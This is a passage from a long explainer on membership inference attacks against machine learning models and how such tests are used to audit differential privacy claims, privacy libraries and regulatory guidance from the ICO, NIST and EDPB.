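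Shokri and his co-authors have responded with attacks designed for language models. One is CAMIA, which he developed with researchers at the browser company Brave. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some tokens reveal much more than others. Brave's post *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* gives the example of "Harry Potter". If the full name has already appeared in a passage, any decent model will predict "Potter" after "Harry". If "Harry" is the only context, a confident prediction of "Potter" is better evidence of memorisation. CAMIA tracks how the model's uncertainty changes through the text and adjusts for repetition. On arXiv papers, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the true positive rate from 20.11% to 32.00% at a false positive rate of 1%.

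That result comes from MIMIR, a benchmark whose fairness is disputed. Its creators started from a random split, which should make members and non-members similar, and then removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Tao and Shokri say the random split avoids a large difference between the groups. Meeus and colleagues warn that the later filtering could reintroduce a large difference, because the non-members that remain are the more unusual ones.

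*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to correct for such differences. The method estimates how adding a text to the training data changes its membership score, much as a medical researcher estimates a drug's effect when the patients who took it already differed from those who didn't. A classifier first estimates from the text alone how likely each text is to be a member. Non-members that look more like members then get more weight. A non-member with an estimated probability of 80% gets a weight of 4, and one with 20% gets a weight of 0.25.

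The researchers checked the method on a small language model that they fine-tuned on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. A simple attack had an AUC above 95% when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration. The correction lowered this to about 60%, close to the result when the non-members were Biden titles left out of the fine-tuning. They also applied the correction to a larger Pythia model, using six text collections that deduplication had skewed. The apparent signal largely disappeared for arXiv, GitHub and PubMed text.

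This casts doubt on CAMIA's arXiv figure but doesn't refute it. Even and colleagues tested a simpler attack on a different size of model, and CAMIA might detect something that the simpler attack misses. But its improvement from 20% to 32% could also reflect better detection of the differences between the two groups, and only a corrected or properly randomized test can distinguish these explanations. The correction works only if every kind of member text also had some chance of appearing among the non-members, and it can adjust only for differences that the classifier detects.

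The evidence for token-level InfoRMIA is stronger on models that Tao and Shokri fine-tuned themselves, where they knew which texts were members. The test scores each token against the other tokens the model could have chosen, then averages the scores over the text. On a model fine-tuned for one pass through a set of news articles, it caught 20.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. So membership inference can work on language models, at least after fine-tuning. The version that scores whole texts caught 23.0% and had the higher AUC in all four comparisons, so scoring by token did not make the test stronger overall.

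Token scores are more useful than a single score for each text for showing what a model has memorised. In a dataset with synthetic personal details marked in the text, the private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the others. Two of the ten most strongly memorised texts contained no private tokens. An auditor who saw only the score for each text could have spent time on harmless passages and missed a leaked phone number in a long document.

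### Auditors and outsiders

A company's own auditor can avoid most of these problems. The auditor knows the training data, can leave out a random sample of records, and can sometimes retrain the model, at least at the fine-tuning stage. The auditor can therefore measure the false positive rate directly.

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book is in a much weaker position. To prove it, they need to know how often the test would flag the book if the company had not used it. Measuring this directly would require a model trained on the same data without the book, which only the company could build. Testing other books is an imperfect substitute, because they may differ from the author's book in ways that affect the score.

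Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, show how a defendant could exploit this in court. Suppose an investigator presents a list of images that a test has identified as training data, along with the test's low false positive rate. The defendant then finds or generates similar images that were certainly not in the training data and asks the judge to run the test on them. In their experiments, the false positive rate on such images was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu conclude that a positive result can guide an investigation but should not serve as proof on its own the way a DNA match might.

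An insurer or a blackmailer can harm a patient by acting on a probable match, even if the test is too unreliable to use as proof in court. A hospital therefore has no reason to ignore the test just because it wouldn't hold up there.

Outsiders can run a more reliable test if they prepare in advance. One remedy Meeus and colleagues discuss is to insert unique random sequences into text before a model trains on it. An author could generate 1,000 such sequences, publish one chosen at random and keep the rest private. If a model later assigns the published sequence a higher probability than all 999 others, that would happen by chance 1 time in 1,000. But this doesn't work for books already in print.

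## How membership tests check differential privacy

An auditor can measure how well one membership test works, but someone may later invent a stronger one. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how well any such test can work. It requires enough randomness in training that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome only slightly.

Call the training method M, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

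P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make an outcome. An epsilon of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, and an epsilon of 8 about 3,000. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, often 0.00001. Smaller values of both mean stronger privacy.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). For each record in a small random batch, it computes a gradient, which determines how that record would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any gradient above a set size to limit each record's influence, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the model.

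### The limit on every membership test

Suppose D includes a patient's record and D′ leaves it out. Any membership test answers "in" for some models and "out" for the rest. Take S to be the models for which it answers "in". The probability on the left of the definition is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

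Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can perform, including tests that nobody has invented yet. With an epsilon of 2 and a negligible delta, for example, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can identify at most 7.4% of members.

Rearranging the formula turns a test result into a lower bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose a company claims an epsilon of 2 with a negligible delta. An auditor trains 1,000 models with one patient's record and 1,000 without it. The membership test flags 300 of the first group (30%) and 10 of the second (1%) as trained on the record. The estimate of epsilon is the natural log of the ratio of these rates, ln(30), or about 3.4.

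Some of that could be luck, especially with only 10 false positives. The auditor therefore calculates a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of values compatible with the count, for each rate. The interval is 27.2% to 32.9% for the true positive rate and 0.5% to 1.8% for the false positive rate. Combining the lowest true positive rate with the highest false positive rate gives a bound of about 2.7, which still refutes the company's claim.

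*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used this kind of calculation and showed that the number of trials limits how high the bound can be. With 500 trials on each side and 99% confidence, the bound cannot exceed 4.54, even if the test is perfect and the method has no privacy protection.

### Why a failed attack proves little

If the proof is right and the code follows it, the true epsilon is somewhere between the proof's upper limit on leakage and the lower limit found by an attack.

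The lower bound can be far too low. Jagielski and colleagues trained models on photos of clothing with the gradient limit but no noise, which gives no privacy guarantee. A standard attack, which plants records with a distinctive pattern in the training data, produced a lower bound of at most 0.11. Their own attack reached the maximum of 4.54 when every model started from the same parameters. An auditor with only the first attack might have thought the method very private. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish an algorithm's privacy by experiment alone, because nobody can anticipate every future attack.

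A failed attack doesn't show that the software is correct either. If a bug raises the true epsilon from 2 to 6 and the audit gives a lower bound of 1.5, the result is still consistent with the company's claim that epsilon is 2.

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that removes outlying records during training. The proved epsilon stayed the same and accuracy hardly fell, but the audited epsilon dropped to about 0 in their main tests. They accept that the filtered method may be more private than the theory predicts, or that the audits may be missing something.

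Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to lower the audited epsilon as well as the proved one. Developers might then learn to defeat the known tests without protecting anyone. Modi and colleagues tried to guard against this by designing attacks against their own filter, and the filter still lowered the audited epsilon. But only the proved epsilon covers attacks they didn't think of.

### Neighbouring datasets and a single model

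In slides from 2021, Shokri told the audience to "recognize the difference" between two questions. One was whether an adversary can distinguish two models trained on neighbouring datasets. The other was whether an adversary with one model can tell if a record was in its training data.

The two cases differ in what the error rates average over. In the first, the record and all the other data stay fixed, and only the randomness of training varies. Those are the probabilities in the definition of differential privacy. In the second, the model stays fixed and the rates average over many records. That average can easily miss a violation of differential privacy, because the guarantee covers every patient and the average can hide a few who are badly exposed. Ye and colleagues make the same criticism of attacks designed for high average accuracy.

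Auditors therefore look for the worst case, usually by adding canaries to the training data, which are records chosen because they should be easy to detect. Jagielski and colleagues designed canaries that differed from the real data along the direction where that data varied least, so that their effect would stand out even after DP-SGD had shrunk their gradients. For models trained on shopping histories with a proved epsilon of 4, these canaries gave a lower bound on epsilon of 0.46, compared with 0.04 from an ordinary membership test.

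The choice of canary still matters in newer systems. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, audited a method that generates synthetic text using private votes from users' devices. The method had a proved epsilon of 1.695. With real users as canaries, their strongest attacks gave lower bounds on epsilon of 0.56 for Yelp reviews and 0.68 for tweets. With artificial users whose records were random strings, the bound rose to about 1.1 for both.

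No real user writes random strings, so the higher figure tests the guarantee better than it measures a typical user's exposure. But the lower figures could be too low, since a better attack on real users might exist.

### From many training runs to one

Researchers other than Shokri developed most of these audits, though they built on membership inference. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) credits Shokri and his co-authors with coining the term "membership inference attack" and first applying such attacks to machine learning.

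In 2021, Milad Nasr and colleagues let the auditor see every step of training and insert gradients of any kind, which is much more power than an outsider would have. Under those conditions, the audited epsilon came close to the proved one. This showed that nobody could prove a much smaller epsilon without assuming a weaker attacker. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, then reduced the number of training runs an audit needs by using what they knew about the noise in DP-SGD. They encouraged developers to include such audits in their routine software tests.

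Even a few extra runs are too many for a very large model. Steinke and colleagues need only one training run, because they test many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and scores each canary on how much it looks like a member. The auditor then guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

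If delta is negligible, differential privacy limits the chance that each guess is right to e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is about 73% when epsilon is 1. An auditor who made 1,000 guesses and got 850 right could confidently reject a claim that epsilon is 1, since that guarantee allows at most about 731 on average. Earlier researchers had also tested many records in one model, but they had to assume that the results were independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the calculation is valid without that assumption.

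They tried the method on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training photos and 5,000 canaries. The auditor could again see every training step and insert gradients. For proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At an epsilon of 8, the model's accuracy was 76% with the audit and 78% without it.

Saving computation makes the bounds looser. In a simplified test with 100,000 examples and bell-shaped noise, the true epsilon was 4.38, but the best bound was only 2.675, from 1,510 guesses of which 1,439 were right. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also finds that careful tuning cannot close the gap for this kind of noise.

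Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no guess doesn't record how high the score was. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the scores themselves. A canary's score in DP-SGD is the sum of many small noisy signals, so the scores of included and excluded canaries each form approximately a bell curve. The auditor estimates both curves and calculates epsilon from how much they overlap. On CIFAR-10 with a proved epsilon of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with about 3.3 from Steinke and colleagues' method. The auditor still needs to see inside the training process, and the bound relies on the bell curves being a good approximation.

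Canaries can also interfere with each other. If two are similar, training on one can make the other look like a member even when the auditor left it out. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) choose canaries that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect one another's, then adjust them to increase the difference between these two effects. Their method detected more leakage than earlier ways of designing canaries for single-run audits, and it reduced the computation needed to design them by a factor of up to 100.

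### Audits with no new training

An outsider can't randomly choose which records go into the training data of a model that already exists. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records that the auditor knows were in the training data and others that the auditor knows were not.

Unfair comparisons are a problem here too. If the members are older books and the non-members are newer ones, an audit that doesn't correct for this difference could indicate a privacy violation even if the model leaked nothing.

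The researchers estimate how well each record's features alone predict its membership, as in the causal correction described earlier for language models. One version of the audit treats the difference between members and non-members as a separate source of leakage and removes its effect from the total. Another adjusts each guess separately, so that a correct guess about an obviously recent book gets little weight. Using synthetic images and generated text as non-members, they obtained lower bounds above zero on CIFAR-10 and on a small GPT-2 model. If the features of members and non-members hardly overlap, however, the correction leaves little evidence of leakage.

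### Bugs in privacy libraries

A proof of differential privacy holds for a piece of software only if the software correctly implements the algorithm in the proof. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source differential privacy libraries, including Opacus, Diffprivlib and SmartNoise SDK, and found 13 violations that undermined the libraries' guarantees.

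They found the bugs with a tool that runs the program on one dataset and records the output of each step that adds noise. The tool then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and replays those recorded outputs. If the parts of the program that should receive only noisy results still differ between the two runs, private data has leaked into them. They didn't rely on membership tests of finished models. Such a test may need an impractical number of runs to detect a bug in a complicated program, and it can't show which line of code is wrong.

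The tool also checks whether each step adds enough noise. For example, a program might add enough noise for a total that one person can change by at most 1, even though an earlier mistake lets one person change it by 5. The tool compares these two numbers directly. If the auditor doesn't trust a noise function, the tool runs statistical tests on that function alone.

Membership inference is not always the best way to check a privacy claim. It can reveal a fault without access to the code, but a developer who has access can often find the fault faster by inspecting the code.

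### When the proof counts too much

An audited epsilon may be lower than the proved one because the attack was weak, or because the proof assumes that the attacker sees more than any real attacker would. The standard proofs for DP-SGD add up the leakage from every step, as if the developer had published every intermediate model. The proved epsilon therefore grows with each pass through the data, even if the developer releases only the final model.

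Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, show how much the standard limit on leakage can overstate the risk. Two training runs might differ only in whether they include one patient's record. Whenever a batch leaves that record out, both runs follow the same update rule and add fresh noise, which makes the two models harder to tell apart, so the effect of earlier batches fades. They prove that if the intermediate models stay hidden, the limit on leakage levels off instead of growing with every pass over the data. After more than a few passes, it is substantially lower than the standard limit.

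The proof covers only smooth, strongly convex loss functions, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Some simple models have such a loss, but neural networks generally don't.

For neural networks, audits suggest that hiding the intermediate models may help much less in the worst case. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited models with a proved epsilon of 10 without looking at their internal parameters. They chose the starting parameters to make leakage as easy as possible to detect, which the standard proof allows. With 1,000 training records, the lower bounds on epsilon were 7.21 on handwritten digits and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, they fell to 6.48 and 4.96. A stronger attack or a better proof could close the remaining gap.

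### From membership to other attacks

A patient may care less about membership than about whether an attacker can learn their diagnosis. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that a limit on the success of every membership test also limits the success of attacks that single out one person in the data (a step towards re-identifying them), infer an unknown attribute, or reconstruct a record.

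Any attack that infers private information about a record from a model can also serve as a membership test. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diagnoses, and an attacker uses the model to guess which. A tester who knows the true diagnosis answers "in" whenever the guess is right. If the patient's record wasn't in the training data, the guess is right 10% of the time, which is the test's false positive rate. If the record was in the data, the attack's success rate is the test's true positive rate. The attack therefore can't succeed more often than the best possible membership test with a 10% false positive rate. With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, differential privacy limits that test's true positive rate to about 27%.

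The proof assumes an attacker who already knows every other record in the dataset, so it also covers weaker attackers. Kulynych and colleagues get tighter upper limits on risk than earlier methods by using the whole curve of possible error rates instead of a single epsilon and delta. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, epsilon was 10.6. By a standard calculation, an attack could raise the chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. A more detailed calculation put the limit at 73 points, and theirs put it at 52. In a text-classification experiment that capped the increase in risk at 15 points, their method let them use less noise, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

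This strongly supports treating membership as the basic privacy risk, but it applies only to a proved limit on all membership tests. An auditor can't put a measured epsilon into the same formula, because a stronger test might give a higher one. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a 2026 SYNTHIA article about the research, says that practical attacks often do poorly even when epsilon is as high as 100, but this likewise is evidence only about the attacks people have tried.

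The limit also depends on how well the attacker could guess without the model. Kulynych and colleagues warn organisations against choosing an unrealistically low figure for this, which could make a release look safer. They also point out that the guarantee protects whatever unit the developer chose. For a language model trained on the web, that unit may have to be a single document, but a person's private details can appear in many documents.

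## Use in official guidance and industry tools

European data protection law gives organisations a reason to measure leakage before they release a model. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to individuals and plans how to reduce them.

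In 2020, Sasi Kumar Murakonda and Shokri proposed using membership inference to quantify privacy risk in data protection impact assessments. They observed that most assessments concentrated on security breaches and illegitimate access to data, although a model can also reveal its training data through its predictions and parameters. Article 35 of the GDPR doesn't require numerical measurements, so organizations can use a membership test for part of the assessment but aren't legally obliged to.

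### Privacy Meter

Murakonda and Shokri presented Privacy Meter, an open-source tool from Shokri's lab, as a way to get those numbers. The user supplies a model, its training data and other data from the same population. The tool runs membership tests on members and non-members, using either the model's predictions alone or its parameters as well. It scores each record by how strongly the test suggests it was in the training data.

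The aggregate report plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate and gives the AUC. It also compares classes, so a hospital could see whether patients who had one procedure are more exposed than the rest. Comparing the results with and without access to the model's parameters can help the hospital decide whether to publish the whole model or only let people query it. The per-record report lists the patients with the highest scores. A high score proves little on its own, because some non-members may score just as high.

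Murakonda and Shokri also suggested using the tool to choose epsilon. A developer would train models at several values, measure the leakage from each, and pick one with an acceptable result. This could justify a larger epsilon and a more accurate model. But the measurements reflect only the attacks used, and the developer can't recall a published model if someone later invents a better attack.

The current version of Privacy Meter offers more kinds of audit. The developers' instructions, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, cover the range tests and dataset-usage estimates described earlier, as well as ordinary membership inference and lower bounds on epsilon. The ready-made examples are small by today's standards, and the only language model among them is GPT-2. Users have to adapt the code to audit a different one.

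In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the code as 26 April 2025. The version on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, dated from July 2023, before Shokri's group published RMIA. It had 65 downloads in the previous month, though that count excludes anyone who took the newer code from GitHub, where 676 users had starred the project. An auditor who installed the PyPI package would have got outdated tests, and might have judged a model private only because the attack was weak.

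### Adoption by companies

Intel added Privacy Meter to version 1.5 of OpenFL, software for federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their data. If three hospitals train a model this way, each trains on its own patients' records and sends only its updated model to a central server. Those updates can still reveal whether a patient's record was in one hospital's data.

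With the integration, a hospital can test both the shared model and its own update before sending anything. If the update leaks too much, the hospital can withhold it, add noise or leave the project. Hongyan Chang, one of Shokri's PhD students, described this process on Intel's website but gave no figures for how many organisations use the integration.

The integration assumes that every participant follows the training procedure, even if some try to learn what they can from the models they receive. In slides from 2021, Shokri described an attack that breaks this assumption. The attacker alters the shared model so that it does badly on one patient's record. If a hospital has that record, its next round of training will correct the error, and the attacker can then infer that the hospital has it. An audit that assumes participants follow the procedure could miss this risk.

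The OECD lists Privacy Meter in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In April 2026, the OECD's *Privacy Meter* entry had no use cases, and the OECD states there that it doesn't vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue. Shokri belongs to the OECD's expert group on AI, data and privacy, according to its *Reza Shokri* profile. His membership gives him some access to policymakers, but neither it nor the listing shows that organisations use the tool.

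Google has its own membership tests in TensorFlow Privacy, its library for training models with differential privacy. Song and Marn announced them in *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow* (2020) as an "experimental" module for classifiers. The library also includes tests from Princeton University. Song (a different researcher) and Mittal found in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2021) that earlier researchers could severely underestimate leakage by relying on neural networks as attack models and reporting only aggregate results.

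One of Song and Mittal's own tests adapts entropy, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. Ordinary entropy is low whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong. Their version also takes the correct answer into account, so a confident mistake no longer counts as a sign of membership. They also proposed a privacy risk score, which estimates how likely each record is to be a member.

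Meta's tool gives clearer evidence of Shokri's influence on industry. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) implements RMIA alongside LiRA, cites Article 35 as a motivation, and names Privacy Meter as one of the two main open-source libraries for privacy audits. It also says that industry has widely adopted the practice of measuring privacy risk by attack, but supports this with only two citations, one of which is to DP-Auditorium, a library that by the paper's own account doesn't use membership inference.

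In their demonstration, the reported epsilon depended on how the audit was run. On the same CIFAR-10 model, LiRA gave an epsilon of 2.37 when about half the reference models had trained on each tested record, but 1.11 when it used only models that hadn't.

Unusually, PrivacyGuard summarises its results by calculating a 95% confidence interval for epsilon at each of several hundred thresholds and reporting the highest upper end. A cautious lower bound would use the lower end, as in the earlier example of a company that claimed an epsilon of 2. Meta's figure may be a useful warning, but it can overstate the leakage the test has demonstrated. A regulator who received an "empirical epsilon" from two companies would need to know how each had calculated it.

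### What official bodies ask for

Three official documents discuss membership inference by name. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023). NIST, the US standards agency, issued *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

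| Body | Names membership inference as a threat? | Recommends testing for it? | Requires a metric or threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Yes | Tells organisations that provide models to others to assess the risk, but doesn't specify a test | No |
| NIST | Yes | Recommends privacy audits to complement proofs of differential privacy | No |
| EDPB | Yes | Includes it among tests that regulators may consider | No metric, but for a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data must be "insignificant" |

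The ICO's example, which resembles Shokri's, is a model trained on hospital records to predict when patients will go home. Finding out that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they visited one of the hospitals. The ICO considers membership inference less of a risk when the training data covers many people from the general population, and potentially serious when everyone in it has dementia or HIV. An organisation could assess that risk with Privacy Meter or another method.

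The ICO's audit toolkit is similarly open. One of the controls in its *Information security and integrity* section is to have security measures that prevent membership inference. According to *ICO Guidance*, a summary by the security vendor Kiteworks, the ICO's newer guidance on AI-powered security threats names seven kinds of attack, and membership inference isn't one of them. Most of the seven, such as phishing and malware, are ways to break into an organisation, so the omission doesn't suggest that the ICO has changed its mind about leakage from models.

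NIST lists Privacy Meter and TensorFlow Privacy as public libraries that implement membership inference attacks. It recommends audits for training methods that use differential privacy, not for every model trained on personal data. NIST's separate *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is for organisations that need to judge a vendor's claims about differential privacy. It focuses on the guarantee itself and the common mistakes developers make when they implement the mathematics.

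The EDPB comes closest to what Shokri wants. It tells regulators to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests, and gives membership inference as an example of what those tests could cover. It says regulators should ideally also check that the developer's documentation includes metrics on re-identification, an account of who tested the model and how, and the results. But the EDPB calls its list "non-prescriptive", and no item on it is conclusive. It warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

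Shokri's talks overstate what this guidance requires. In 2022, he correctly reported that the ICO and NIST had named membership inference as a threat, and that the ICO recommended identifying such threats and reducing the risk. He also concluded that organisations "must account for and estimate" the risks from models, because the ICO's investigators would use its framework to check compliance. The ICO does expect an assessment, but it doesn't require a numerical estimate. His 2021 slides cited a consultation draft from the ICO and a draft taxonomy from NIST. The later versions still name the threat without setting a metric.

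### Is a model personal data?

Shokri's claim that large models "need to be considered as some type of personal data" would have major legal consequences, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Suppose a company trains a model unlawfully on patients' records. In the EDPB's view, the unlawful training might affect whether using the model is lawful if the model still contains personal data, but shouldn't if the company can show that the model is anonymous.

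Neither the ICO nor the EDPB goes as far as Shokri. The ICO says that models can "inadvertently contain personal data", and that a few types store some of their training records by design. The EDPB says that some models trained on personal data are not anonymous, such as a model designed to imitate a particular person's voice. Regulators have to decide case by case whether models that aren't designed to provide personal data are anonymous.

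The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. It says regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time involved.

Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a hospital would need to check the results for individual patients, as Knolle and colleagues recommend, not just the average.

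But even a high score for one patient doesn't prove that the model is personal data. The EDPB mentions membership inference as a reason to examine a model carefully, but doesn't say that a successful test is enough. The regulator would also have to ask whether an outsider without the hospital's data and access could realistically run the test and link the result to an identifiable person.

Extraction tests address the EDPB's conditions more directly. Melis and colleagues took 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia-12B, an open language model, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 4.5% of the emails.

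Most chatbots choose tokens with some randomness, so a user who keeps trying may succeed eventually. If the chance of reproducing a passage in one attempt is p, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With random sampling, 6.8% of the emails had a p, the chance of success on each attempt, above 1%. A user who made 100 attempts at one of these would have at least a 63% chance of success. A regulator can relate that figure to "the likelihood of obtaining personal data from queries" more easily than they can relate an AUC to it. But the figure covers only one kind of prompt, and not every email contains sensitive information.

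Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a specialist in protecting the confidentiality of statistical data, thinks people exaggerate these dangers. Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* summarises his case. An attacker has to carry out a successful attack before learning anything from a model, whereas a leaked database exposes its records immediately. He also argues that membership inference leads to firm conclusions only under two conditions, which most training datasets don't meet:

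- The training data covers the whole population. Otherwise, a person whom the attacker suspects of being in the data can say that the matching record belongs to somebody else.
- Everyone who shares the person's visible attributes also has the same confidential attribute. Otherwise, the attacker can't tell which value belongs to that person.

The first condition matters most when the attacker knows only a few common facts, such as age and postcode. It matters less in Shokri's example because the attacker has a patient's full set of test results, which probably match nobody else's. The hospital's model meets the second condition because everyone in its training data has the disease. Domingo-Ferrer may be right that such datasets are uncommon, but the patients in them are still at risk.

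He also argues that no published attack is both reliable and practical to run against a model that performs well and doesn't overfit. Meta's demonstration gives him some support. Its CIFAR-10 models were about 97% accurate on training data and 85% on new data, so they did overfit, yet the best attack had an AUC of only 61%. But the ICO warns that avoiding overfitting doesn't eliminate the risk, and a regulator has to judge the model a company released, which may overfit.

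Domingo-Ferrer's argument is therefore a better reason to reject Shokri's general claim about large models than to skip the test on a particular model. The EDPB's approach allows for Domingo-Ferrer's points about cost and uncertainty, since it considers only the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A convincing result from a realistic attack would be strong evidence against a company's claim that its model is anonymous. It wouldn't establish whether the company had a lawful reason to use the data, or how much harm the exposure would do.

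A weak result is harder to use because the EDPB doesn't say what true positive rate or AUC counts as "insignificant". It tells regulators to consider whether developers used techniques such as differential privacy, but it doesn't specify an acceptable epsilon. A hospital that finds an AUC of 70% for one patient's record has no official figure to compare it with.
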